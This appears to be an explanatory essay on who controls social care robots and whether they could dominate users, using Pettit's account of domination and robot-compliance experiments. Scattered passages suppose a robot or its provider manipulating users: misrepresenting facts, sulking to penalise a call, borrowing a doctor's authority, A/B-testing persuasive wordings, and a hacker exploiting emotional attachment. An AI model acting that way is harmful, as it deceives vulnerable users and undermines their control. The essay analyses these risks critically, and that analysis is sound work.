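# Human control of socially interactive robots and the risk that they dominate their users

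## Social robots, control and domination

A social robot is a robot with a body that interacts with people through speech, gaze, gesture, touch or displayed emotion. A character on a phone screen may hold the same conversation, but it cannot turn its head towards someone who enters the room or lie in a patient's lap. Machines with lifelike behaviour go back at least to the 1950s, when William Grey Walter built his small wheeled "tortoises"; robots designed to engage people socially date from the 1990s. Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, keeps people with dementia company in care homes. The humanoid Pepper has led exercises for care home residents, researchers have tried the smaller humanoid Nao with autistic children, and families keep the robot dog Aibo as a toy or a pet. Newer robots display a wider range of emotions. According to AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch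 emotional-mode control* (2026), the Chinese manufacturer UBTECH unveiled lifelike robots this year that can display more than 20 emotional states, and a draft Chinese standard would cover humanoids that work close to people in home care, care for older people, childcare and public services.

Many of these products are also companion systems, which are robots or programs offered to people for company or emotional support. Some companion systems are chatbots with no body, and findings about them do not necessarily hold for robots. A robot's provider is the company that makes, updates or runs it.

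Public counts of robots mostly cover humanoids, and they disagree. *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang, 2026) quotes an industry ministry official who put Chinese production at over 40,000 by the end of June and expected it to pass 100,000 for the year. *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) counted only about 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half and projected a little over 50,000 for the year. The first source counts robots built and the second counts robots shipped, but that difference seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. By either count, few of these robots are in homes. Entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data accounted for more than 60% of shipments, service and guidance for about 19%, and factories and warehouses for most of the rest.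 UBTECH has nonetheless started a brand, UWORLD, for companionship, education and entertainment at home. These figures exclude Paro and Aibo, which are not humanoid.

The way these robots produce speech has also changed. Developers of a scripted robot write its lines in advance, along with rules for which line follows which input, so someone at the company has read every sentence a user will hear. Because this limits what the robot can say, researchers who wanted a more capable partner for their experiments often used a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person operates a robot that participants believe is autonomous. A generative robot produces its speech with a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Software converts the user's words into text and adds it to the provider's standing instructions and a record of the conversation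 so far. The model then generates a reply piece by piece, and a synthetic voice speaks it. Nobody reads the reply before the user hears it. The provider shapes the kind of thing the robot tends to say on any subject the user raises, and can change this in every household at once by rewriting the instructions.

### Who holds which part of the control

People can have more or less control over a social robot. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, distinguishes five aspects of control, each of which comes in degrees: whether the robot follows one's values, wishes or instructions; whether one understands it, and in how much detail; whether one can monitor it; whether one can intervene, and how precisely and easily; and whether one can change, update or stop it. Control can also be more or less direct. A driver who turns the steering wheel controls the car's direction directly, while a passenger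 who instructs a chauffeur controls it indirectly. Control can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver stays in control even in bad weather or when tired, while a poor driver does so only in good conditions. Someone who had all five aspects in full, in every circumstance, would have maximum control. Nyholm doubts that complete control over a humanlike robot is always desirable, and points out that in practice different people tend to hold different aspects of control.

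In a hypothetical case, an 84-year-old widow lives alone with a generative robot that reminds her to take her tablets, chats with her in the evenings and places calls to her son. The son pays for the subscription and has an app on his phone. The provider is a company in another city.

Whose wishes the robot follows depends on the subject. It usually does what the widow asks aloud, but it also follows the schedule her son entered on the tablet, and when her wishes conflict with the provider's standing instructions, it follows the instructions. The understanding that control requires is even more fragmented, and nobody has all of it. The widow knows the robot's habits, her son knows the settings, and the engineers know the instructions and the model, but even the engineers cannot fully explain why the model produced one sentence rather than another.

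The ability to monitor the robot is divided differently. The widow hears everything it says in her flat but cannot see what it transmits. Her son sees a list of missed tablets. The provider, if it keeps recordings, can compare her evenings with those of thousands of other customers. The widow can intervene by interrupting the robot or sending it out of the room, which gives her direct but coarse control. Her son can change the schedule from his phone, and the provider can rewrite the robot's instructions. All three can stop the robot in some sense. The widow can switch it off, her son can cancel the subscription, and the provider can end the service or release an update that replaces the personality she has grown used to.

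Her share of control looks smallest in robustness. Her control may fail when she is hoarse, confused or lying on the floor out of reach of the switch, which is when the robot's behaviour matters most. The provider keeps its control in all these cases and loses it only in rarer events, such as a bankruptcy or a break-in to its servers. The robot in this example is thoroughly under human control, but she has very little of that control.

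People may not notice how little control they have over a social robot. Psychologists use the term sense of agency for a person's feeling of causing an action and its results, and this feeling can be mistaken. Someone whose robot responds promptly to small requests may feel in charge while a company decides everything else. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, calls for studies that go beyond short laboratory tasks and follow people over time in real settings. A person's sense of control could diverge from their actual control far more over months with a robot at home than during a half-hour task.

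### Influence, manipulation and domination

Influence, in the broadest sense, is any change that a robot causes in what a person believes, feels or does. Much of it is unobjectionable. If the widow takes her tablets because the robot reminded her, that is compliance, meaning that she did what the robot suggested. Compliance becomes overtrust when she relies on the robot more than its reliability warrants, for instance by taking a second dose because the robot failed to register the first. Persuasion changes her mind as well as her behaviour. Over time she may form an attachment, a bond in which she seeks closeness, comfort and security from the robot and feels distress when they are apart. She may also develop emotional dependence, relying on the robot for comfort or to manage her mood in a way that she finds hard to reduce.

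Manipulation is a narrower kind of influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. A robot that accurately reminds a user that her doctor prescribed the tablets for her blood pressure gives her a reason to consider. A robot may also get her to take them with a tearful face and a trembling voice, which its provider uses because it has found that lonely customers give in to them. That is manipulation, but the boundary is not sharp, since honest persuasion often involves some emotion.

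Domination differs from both because it need not involve any influence. The idea comes from Roman law and politics, where a slave counted as unfree however much latitude the master allowed. Its best-known modern defender, the philosopher Philip Pettit, defines it in two steps in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). Someone interferes in a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it (which includes deceit and manipulation), or credibly threatening to do one of these. A person is dominated in a choice when another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will, even if the agent never does. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets the worker speak at election time. The worker is still dominated, because speaking out depends on the employer's permission.

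The robot in the widow's flat could interfere in all three ways. If she wants to phone her son, it could fail to place the call (removal), place it and then sulk for the rest of the evening (a small penalty), or tell her that he is busy when he is not (misrepresentation). A provider that has never arranged any of this, and has no wish to, may still be able to. If only the company's own goodwill prevents it, she is in the worker's position. On Pettit's account, she can be dominated without knowing it, although the dominating party has to be aware of its power. Her choice to phone her son falls under the basic liberties, which include managing one's own affairs and communicating with others. Pettit reserves the serious complaint, domination of the person and not just of a stray choice, for these liberties. Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues from the same account that liberties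 of this kind increasingly depend on AI systems, including some that look innocent.

This account may be too broad. A nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it, and a persuasive talker could trick gullible people out of their savings. If the mere capacity to do such things is enough for domination, then every carer dominates every patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) sets out the main replies. One is that only actual or attempted interference dominates, but then a wife who keeps a violent husband calm by flattering him would not count as dominated so long as the flattery worked. Another is to consider only what the powerful can do without risking a penalty. On this view, a nurse who would lose her job and face prosecution for harming a patient lacks the relevant power.

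The second reply suits social robots better because it replaces a dispute over a word with questions one can investigate: what would happen to the provider if it did interfere, and who would find out? It also means that a company's promise to treat its users kindly is no check unless somebody else can enforce it, since Pettit and those who share this view deny that self-restraint by the powerful reduces domination at all. Customers' freedom to leave is a limited check, but attachment and emotional dependence make leaving harder. A robot's influence can therefore weaken one of the few checks its user has, even if nobody intended it to.

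### The robot, the provider and the intruder

People usually imagine a dominating robot as a machine that pursues its own objective against its user's wishes. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Nyholm quotes, warned in 1960 that if we use a machine we cannot effectively interfere with, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want. A social robot's objective could be quite ordinary. A robot whose training rewarded long conversations might learn to keep the widow talking when she would otherwise have phoned a friend, even though nobody at the company had asked for that.

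Whether this would be domination depends on what counts as an agent. On the standard view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, only agents can dominate, and an agent must be able to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. Pettit also requires that the dominating party be aware of its power. Computer scientists, Nyholm notes, use the word far more loosely, for any system that perceives its surroundings and acts in pursuit of goals. A generative robot is plainly an agent in this loose sense, but whether it is one in the strict sense is an open question. The encyclopedia describes a close parallel in warehouses where software assigns the work and cuts the hours of those who fall behind, and where workers cannot contest its decisions. Some theorists take such cases to show that a system can dominate without any agent behind it. Pettit's allies answer that the firm dominates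 its workers through the software. The dispute matters for who should answer for the harm, but the widow needs a way to stop the steering whichever side is right.

These doubts do not apply to the provider, because a company can form intentions and act on them, and it knows what its updates can do. *Digital Domination* (2025) makes a similar case about algorithms in general, arguing that they can influence people below the level of awareness, that those people have little power over them, and that technology executives gain power as a result. With a robot, a further difficulty is that the provider is out of sight. Horstmann and Krämer (2022), in *The Fundamental Attribution Error in Human-Robot Interaction*, had 394 people take an online quiz with friendly or harsh feedback from the robot Pepper. Some read beforehand that the robot generated the feedback by itself, others that programmers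 had written it in advance. Those who believed the feedback was the robot's own credited the robot with more agency, competence and responsibility. Yet when people rated how sociable the robot was and how pleasant the exchange had been, only the friendliness of the feedback, and not its stated source, had a direct effect.

The paper interprets this as a sign of the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character and neglect the circumstances. Taking a quiz on a screen is very different from living with a robot, and the study measured ratings, not obedience. Still, if people judge a robot by lines they know a company wrote, they may be slow to complain to the company. Relatives and care homes can be overlooked in the same way. The son with his app has some power over his mother through the robot, and she may mistake his decisions for the robot's quirks.

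An intruder who takes over the robot has the least restrained power of all, for as long as the takeover lasts. In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* (2009), Scheutz imagined a hacker who seizes control of a personal robot and exploits its owner's bond with it to recommend products the hacker wants to sell. People evolved to form attachments with partners who reciprocate, and empathy and guilt normally limit exploitation between humans. A robot can elicit the same attachment without that restraint, since it will most likely be incapable of feeling bad about what it does. Scheutz considered the danger very large, possibly including the destruction of human societies, and proposed giving robots emotional mechanisms of their own as a basis for feelings about themselves and others.

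The warning relied on a hypothetical case, at a time when the household robots on sale were vacuum cleaners and toy dogs. Its central point, that a one-sided bond gives leverage to whoever operates the robot, does not depend on the technology of the time and applies to a provider with a sales target as well as to a thief. The remedy is less convincing, because a hacker who can dictate the robot's recommendations could presumably switch off its conscience too, and a provider could leave the conscience out. Better security would protect users more effectively against hackers, but not against the provider.

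### Fear of robots that can disregard commands

People find the thought of a disobedient robot disturbing. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed participants in the United States a video of robots performing various tasks. One group learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, the other that they could only follow commands. The researchers then measured two kinds of perceived threat: "realistic" threats to jobs, resources and safety, and threats to human identity, the sense that humans are distinct. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023), a survey of research on robot security, reports that the study recruited 176 people through Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace.

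The group that saw supposedly autonomous robots rated robots in general as more threatening in both ways, held more negative attitudes towards them, and was more opposed to robotics research. A mediation analysis, which tests whether one measured factor can statistically account for the link between two others, suggested that both kinds of threat helped explain the group's more negative attitudes and greater opposition, with realistic threats often having the stronger effect.

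This finding is useful evidence about public feeling and helps to explain why makers might want to advertise their robots as obedient, but it has almost no bearing on risk. The participants watched a video; no robot asked anything of them, and nobody measured whether they could have resisted or stopped one. They gave opinions of robots as a class after a description that combined acting autonomously with being able to disregard orders, so we cannot tell which of the two alarmed them. The robots people fear most may also be less dangerous to them, since people are likely to be on their guard with a robot that frightens them and to relax with one that seems harmless.

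The ability to disregard a command is also not dangerous in itself. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that decline instructions, includes a scene in which a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can lift the crate anyway and risk dropping it, refuse and express worry, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. Most people would prefer to be near the robot that offers the dolly. Deference means leaving every decision to a person, including the decision to switch the robot off. It has much to recommend it, but its value depends on which person the robot defers to. The robots that Złotowski and colleagues presented as non-autonomous could only follow human commands. Such robots would be ideal for a provider that wanted to steer its customers, or an intruder who wanted their savings, if that provider or intruder could give the commands.

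## How robots get people to comply

A robot that follows every command from its provider can still give commands to its user. Each morning, for example, the widow's robot rolls up to her chair, turns its head towards her, says her name and tells her that it is time for her tablet.

People normally use social cues such as movement, gaze, speech and displayed emotion to recognise that someone is addressing them. The widow responds to the robot's cues much as she would to a visitor's. She looks up, listens and feels that she should answer. She may then comply because she trusts the robot to have kept better count of her tablets than she has. She may also feel obliged to, because refusing a polite request is awkward. Evidence that the robot makes mistakes ought to weaken her trust, but it may not weaken her sense of obligation.

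Social psychologists draw nearly the same distinction when they study groups. *Moral conformity in a digital world* defines normative conformity as going along with others to fit in and win approval. In informational conformity, people go along because they lack knowledge themselves and think the group understands the situation correctly.

### The automatic social response

In a 1996 book, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people respond to social cues from computers and other media as they would to real people, without deciding to and often while denying it. They called this the "media equation." In a typical experiment, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as though they were being polite to it.

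Robots give off many more cues than a desktop computer does. *Having a 'mean' robot as your boss might improve your performance* (World Economic Forum, 2018) describes an experiment in which volunteers did the Stroop task, naming the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. They did no better than usual while a pleasant robot watched. When a robot that had behaved unpleasantly watched, they improved about as much as people do under a human supervisor, and its presence had this effect without their needing to trust or obey it.

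People's social response to robots may fade as they get used to them. When Evelien Heyselaar repeated the computer politeness experiment in 2023, participants no longer treated the desktop computer as a social partner. She suggested that the media equation might hold only for technology that is still new to people. Most participants in robot experiments have little experience of robots, so they may respond more strongly than regular users would.

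### Robots in the room and robots on a screen

People may be more likely to comply with a robot in the room, because it can approach them, gesture and look them in the eye. In a well-known experiment by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues, a robot suggested odd and seemingly inadvisable actions, such as throwing books into the trash. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) notes that people complied more often when the robot was physically present than when they saw it on a screen, but that other researchers have not consistently replicated the advantage of physical robots.

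Their own experiment found no such advantage. A life-sized humanoid gave some participants its opinion about a picture, while others got the same opinion from an animated version projected at the same height. People changed their minds about equally often in both groups. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) found that people who had asked to stop a task kept going for 15.6 minutes on average when a coach beside them urged them to continue, and for 11.7 minutes when the coach did so over live video. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and reached it only after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had already practised. These averages cover human coaches as well as robots.

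The two motives may explain part of this disagreement. People have little reason to throw a book away except as a favour or because they were ordered to, so the request depends on their feeling obliged, and a robot's physical presence could plausibly strengthen that feeling. A robot's opinion about a picture is just as informative when the robot appears on a screen. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the experiments also differed in their robots and tasks.

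How a robot uses its body may affect compliance more than whether it has one. Haring and colleagues cite a study in which people followed a robot's suggestions more often when it used gaze, gestures and closeness than when it used only its voice. *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar findings. People evacuated earlier and faster when a robot showed nervousness and fear, and they donated more to a robot collecting for charity when its gaze and facial expressions followed human norms. James Young, who ran some of the first experiments on obedience to robots, warned in *Danger! This robot may be trying to manipulate you* (2021) that humanlike design can make social robots dangerously persuasive. The evidence supports this warning better for humanlike behaviour than for humanlike looks.

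### Robots in charge

Haring and colleagues tested appearance and authority together. In their first experiment, 60 people from a US university campus searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles among decoys. The experimenter introduced a coach called Alex, who would help them practise for a test, and then left. Alex was a woman, a Nao robot (58 centimetres tall) or a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner in a printed shell with a camera on top. Half the participants had the coach in the room, and the other half saw it on live video. Both robots used the same synthetic voice and ran on a program without a hidden operator. The woman followed the same script.

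Participants could practise until they felt ready. The first four times they asked to move on to the test, the coach urged them to continue, beginning with "Please continue with practice" and ending with the claim that continuing was "absolutely essential". The researchers adapted these lines from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter pressed people to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. A fifth request ended the session, and there was no test. The researchers measured compliance as the time between the first request and the fifth.

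A second experiment repeated the procedure with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy. All the coaches were in the room, and they now included Baxter, a mechanical-looking humanoid about six feet tall. The average times were:

| Coach | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter | not used | 7.8 minutes |

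People complied with the human coach at least twice as long as with any robot, and the differences between robots were not statistically significant. On a scale of human likeness from 0 to 100, the Nao scores about 46 and the Roomba less than 1, yet people practised for about the same time with either. Baxter's size gave it no advantage. Cadets, whose training stresses following orders, complied with robots about as long as the civilians did. In both experiments, people spotted targets about as accurately after asking to stop as before, whichever coach they had.

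These times probably overstate the robots' authority. No group practised without a coach, so we do not know how long people would have continued without being urged. Participants also expected a test, and the fake scores always put them just above the pass mark, which gave them a sensible reason to practise more. However, the researchers excluded seven people from the first experiment who did not finish within the hour, some of whom may have been the most compliant. With ten people in each condition, the first experiment could also have missed moderate differences between robots.

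An earlier experiment by Young and his student Derek Cormier, which they describe in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), gave participants no such reason to continue. Participants changed the extensions of computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes, supposedly to provide data for a machine learning system. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked. When they tried to leave, either an actor in a lab coat or a Nao robot with a childlike voice told them to continue, more insistently each time. 86% stayed to the end with the actor, compared with 46% with the robot. People argued with the Nao and offered it compromises. Some thought it might be broken but carried on anyway, which is hard to explain by trust.

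The original paper, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, suggests that participants may have seen the authority as belonging to a person rather than to the robot. They knew that a university had put the Nao in charge, and a hidden operator was choosing its replies. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to other robots, and about half of the participants again continued after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of whether people thought it was autonomous, and suggested that its perceived status as an authority might matter more. If so, a robot at home could borrow authority in the same way, for example by saying "Your doctor wants you to take this," whether or not the doctor had said so.

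People may also stay at a task without working hard at it. SWPS University describes a 2025 version of the file-renaming experiment, by Konrad Maj and colleagues, in which a Pepper robot or a human experimenter urged participants on when they showed signs of reluctance, such as pausing for more than ten seconds. Participants took about 82 seconds per file with the robot and 23 with the human. However, participants in the study by Haring and colleagues kept up their effort, perhaps because they expected a test.

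Authority can even make a robot less persuasive. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had Pepper try to get people to change their answers in attention and memory tasks. According to University of Toronto Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, 32 volunteers took part. For some, Pepper ran the experiment, and for others, a human ran it and Pepper was there to help. Each person did the tasks once with Pepper offering money for correct answers and once with Pepper fining them for wrong ones. Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than as the person in charge, and more persuasive with rewards than with fines.

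Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may not see a robot as a legitimate authority, may find its behaviour domineering, or may feel that it threatens their autonomy. This aversion seemed especially strong among men. They use prospect theory to explain the effect of rewards. The theory holds that people avoid risks when they stand to gain and accept them when they stand to lose. If following the robot felt safer than relying on their own memory, people would follow it more readily when they could win money.

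These results contradict the obedience experiments less than they seem to. Cormier and Young measured whether people would continue a dull job when the one running the session told them to, and a helper would have had little authority to insist. Saunderson and Nejat measured whether people would adopt an answer, which required Pepper to seem right but not to be in charge. Even so, the wider evidence is mixed. McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, reviews one study in which people complied more with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter, and another in which people resisted punishments that a robot administered. He also cites work in which coercive language got more compliance than offers of reward, the opposite of what happened with Pepper.

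Height is another reason not to assume that robots gain power in the same ways as people. Taller people tend to seem more competent and persuasive. Faber and colleagues built a wheeled service table from stackable modules, with no face or voice, and tested it at heights of 95 and 132 centimetres. Forty-four students each finished what they thought was the whole experiment and waited in an armchair for their course credit. A hidden operator then drove the table in, carrying a tablet with an invitation to answer 300 questions. About as many people picked up the tablet from the short robot as from the tall one (17 and 15 out of 22), but they answered an average of 133 questions for the short robot and 81 for the tall one.

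The tall robot also made people more uncomfortable. Interviewees often called the short one cute or nice, but none said they complied because of its height. They said they liked to help or were curious. The effect on the number of answers was only just statistically significant, and the study had no comparison group that found the same tablet on an ordinary table, so we cannot tell how much of the compliance was due to the robot. The direction of the effect is still worth taking seriously, because a maker might choose a short design either to make its robots seem safe or to get customers to do as they are told.

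### Relying on robots that are wrong

Compliance is harmless when the advice is good, so researchers who study overtrust give people a reason to doubt the robot and see whether they follow it anyway. In a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, a robot guided participants to a meeting room, and half of them saw it make obvious navigation mistakes on the way. Smoke then filled the corridor outside and an alarm went off. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building rather than the marked door they had come in through. All 26 people followed it. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered.

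People had some reason to follow the robot. An emergency guide might have information about a fire blocking the main door, and some people may have suspected that a university would not put them in real danger. Following the robot is harder to justify for those who had just seen it get lost, because they had direct evidence that it was unreliable at almost the same task.

Maha Salem and colleagues studied compliance in a house, where forty people met a home robot that either worked properly or made mistakes. The robot then made strange requests, such as asking them to throw away unopened letters or pour orange juice into a plant pot. Those who had seen mistakes rated the robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but were about as willing to do what it asked. Compliance depended more on the kind of request, including whether its effects could be undone. Lower trust did not reduce compliance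 much, which is what one would expect if people complied largely out of obligation or politeness towards the researchers.

Trust mattered more in experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, who tested whether people would drop their own judgement when a robot disagreed. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which kind it was. A robot gave its opinion, and participants chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile. Participants were reminded that mistakes could kill children. The robot described itself as fallible and disagreed with a random half of each person's first answers.

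In the first experiment, 135 people met either the life-sized robot or its projected version. They reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed, and kept it in 98.8% when the robot agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement only 53.8% of their final answers were. In the second experiment, held online, 423 people reversed their identification in 67.3% of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. They reversed only slightly more often for an expressive humanoid (67.9%) than for an inert machine that showed its verdict in a text box (65.1%).

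A careful participant who did better than chance could in principle have worked out that a robot that disagreed with them half the time was guessing. This follows if their mistakes were independent. If the participant is right with probability *p* and the robot with probability *r*, they disagree with probability *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*, which equals one half only if *p* or *r* is one half. But each person saw only 12 trials and never learned which answers were correct. Average confidence was also only about 55 out of 100, and someone who feels that they are guessing cannot infer anything about the robot from how often it disagrees.

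When a participant and the robot disagreed, switching to the robot's answer improved the participant's odds only if the robot was more accurate, and participants in the second experiment rated it as more capable than themselves. They were more likely to switch if they thought the robot was more intelligent, and less likely if they had been sure of their first answer. This suggests that people deferred mostly because they thought the robot knew better, not because they felt obliged to. They were still thinking about the consequences, since they were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. However, the participants were university students and online volunteers playing a deliberately confusing memory game, so we can infer little about trained soldiers. The result applies more directly to someone who cannot remember whether she has taken her medication and has only the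 robot to ask.

### Pressure from groups of robots

In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, participants judged which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had all given the same obviously wrong answer. Many participants went along with the actors on at least some trials. Researchers have since replaced the actors with robots, and their results seem to conflict. *Asch Meets HRI* (Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues, 2023) summarises the main studies. Jürgen Brandstetter and colleagues found that people conformed to human peers but not to a group of Nao robots. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues found the same for adults, but children aged seven to nine gave more wrong answers when a group of Naos did. Nicole Salomons and colleagues found that adults did conform to three small MyKeepon robots.

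Differences in motive explain much of this. An adult who can see which line is longer has nothing to learn from the others and goes along mainly to avoid standing out. Most adults seem to mind standing out among people but not among Naos. Salomons and colleagues used a version of the picture game Dixit, which has no objectively right answer, so people had reason to treat the robots' agreement as a clue. They stopped conforming once the robots had lost their credibility, which suggests they wanted information rather than approval. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) reports similar results from other experiments that separated the two motives. Normative influence was stronger from humans, while informational influence was about equally strong from humans, robots and computers.

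It is less clear why the children conformed. They may have wanted the robots' approval or assumed that machines know the answer, and their wrong answers about lines are consistent with either reason. Three other findings fit this account poorly. Brandstetter and colleagues included ambiguous items, on which adults should have looked to the robots for guidance, and still found no conformity. In an online experiment by Joel Elson and colleagues, 119 young adults judged lines after hearing the answers of seven Nao robots on a simulated video call. About 48% conformed, compared with 74% in Asch's original experiment, though conformity fell sharply in the second half of the trials. In a later study by Xin Qin and colleagues, adults conformed even to a single robot. Vollmer and colleagues had only 20 people in each condition, so they could have missed a modest effect in adults.

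Teenagers may fall between the two age groups in how readily they comply. González-Oliveras and colleagues had 22 secondary school students solve a geometry problem with Furhat, a robot with a face projected onto a head-shaped mask. After each student had produced evidence for the correct solution, the robot proposed a wrong one and defended it with prepared arguments. Three students accepted the robot's solution immediately, eleven accepted it after a debate, and eight did not accept it. The study did not compare the robot with a human tutor or a written explanation, so we cannot say how much of this was due to the robot and how much to a plausible argument. But 14 of the 22 students gave up a correct answer on material they had already studied in class, rather than a guess about a vague picture.

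### When people push back

People also resist robots, sometimes because the robot is trying to influence them. Psychological reactance is the urge to protect one's freedom when someone seems to threaten it, and it can lead people to do the opposite of what they are told. In an earlier study by Jiaxin Xu and colleagues, people watched videos of a robot urging them to sit less. Appeals to their relationship with the robot, such as the robot saying it would like them more if they were active, provoked more reactance than health information and did less to change their intentions.

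The results were different in the live version, *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (Xu, van der Horst and colleagues, 2025), in which 135 people sat on a sofa and played a guessing game with Misty, a small robot with large eyes and a childlike voice. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot. After about ten minutes, Misty announced a break and asked people to stand up and walk around. Misty told some of them that this would make it happy, and told others that research showed active breaks to be healthy. Nearly everyone in both groups stood up, but those given the personal appeal stayed active for an average of 207 of the 307 seconds, compared with 164 for those given the health facts. In the personal appeal group, 25 of 68 people stayed up for the whole break, compared with 12 of 67 in the health facts group.

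This time participants saw little threat to their freedom in either appeal and rated both as socially appropriate. Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier participants were more alert to the pressure because they saw several strategies side by side and only imagined having sat too long. If so, people given only a description of a robot's tactics may predict poorly how they would react to the robot itself. Participants who felt more attached to Misty also stayed active longer after hearing the health facts, but not after the personal appeal. This may be because the personal appeal already kept so many participants on their feet for most of the break.

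Reactance may therefore protect people better against some kinds of influence than others. A robot that threatens fines or insists on its authority gives people something to resist, as Pepper may have done. A small robot that tells people it would be happy if they complied gives them much less to resist, even though it may not feel happiness. Its appeal is closer to manipulation than a direct order is.

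Suspicion can protect people when reactance does not. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a Nao robot held out a container of cookies, sometimes with a two-dollar coin in its other hand. The offer had no obvious motive, so people looked for one, inferred bad intentions, and turned down the free gifts. A request to take one's medicine has an obvious motive, so it is unlikely to arouse the same suspicion.

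People may also overstate their compliance. *Who will you imitate?* reports on a game in a school where children could copy the strange movements of a Nao robot. Most said in a questionnaire that they had imitated the robot, but videos showed that they had copied these movements less than they claimed. They may have given the answer they thought adults wanted. Studies that only ask people whether they would follow a robot could be wrong for the same reason.

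### From the laboratory to the home

Almost all of these experiments lasted less than two hours, and people may comply less as they get used to a robot. Xu and colleagues invited 66 of their participants back after a week to play the game again. Average active time fell from 223 to 165 seconds among those who heard the personal appeal, and from 174 to 115 seconds among those who heard the health facts. The number of people who stayed seated throughout the break rose from five to 18. The researchers suggest that the novelty had worn off or that people felt less need to be polite to a robot they already knew. If compliance fell this much after one meeting, a robot that gave the same reminder every morning might soon have little effect.

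Haring and colleagues, however, cite a robot weight-loss coach that succeeded over a long period of use. People who want to lose weight have their own reasons to listen, so this is weak evidence that a robot could keep getting people to act against their wishes. Xu and colleagues also gave participants nearly the same game and the same kind of appeal twice, and on most measures participants did not grow closer to the robot. A robot that varied what it said and became part of someone's daily life might keep its influence better, particularly if a language model generated its speech.

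The laboratory setting also makes people more likely to comply. Participants have agreed to take part, they usually expect an experimenter to prevent serious harm, and refusing the robot also means disappointing a researcher. Misty's participants had left their phones outside and had little else to do during the break. A person at home can walk away, turn up the television or ask a neighbour. But no experimenter is there to step in if the advice is dangerous, and because the session has no end, the robot may later repeat a request that the person has refused.

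Hidden operators are a smaller problem than they may seem. An operator can give a Wizard of Oz robot human timing and understanding, which could make it more persuasive than an autonomous robot of the same period. But Haring and colleagues used programmed robots that still kept people practising for about ten minutes, and Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no effect of perceived autonomy. Generative robots can now supply some of the conversational skill that once required an operator, so the older results may apply better to them than to the robots sold at the time.

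A larger gap is that the participants were mostly young adults. The average age was 21 among the civilians who worked with Alex, 19 among the cadets, about 24 in the height experiment and 26 in the one with Misty. None of these experiments focused on people in their eighties or people with dementia, who are the intended users of many care robots. An older person might be more sceptical of machines than a student, or might depend on the robot for information that a student could easily check. The children's results show that susceptibility can differ greatly between age groups given the same task.

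A provider could also find and use small effects more easily than a researcher can. Xu and colleagues needed 135 participants to detect that Misty's personal appeal added 43 seconds of activity. A provider with thousands of robots in homes could compare two wordings in an afternoon, keep the more effective one and try another the next day. It could test reminders to stand up or suggestions to renew a subscription this way.

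## Robots that generate their own persuasive speech

The robot coaches called Alex had only four lines for anyone who wanted to stop practising, but a generative robot can keep producing new replies for as long as the person stays in the room. If someone declines to exercise because her knee hurts, it can talk about the knee. If she says she is tired, it can suggest a shorter session or bring up something she told it last week.

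The provider gives up direct control of the wording. Designers can use training and instructions to make some kinds of reply more likely, but a language model selects each piece of text partly at random, so the same instructions can produce different replies. This also complicates research. A researcher studying a scripted robot picks a line and measures how people respond to it. If the robot is generative, the researcher picks only the instructions and also has to find out what the robot says.

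### The Knowledge-based Persuasion Model

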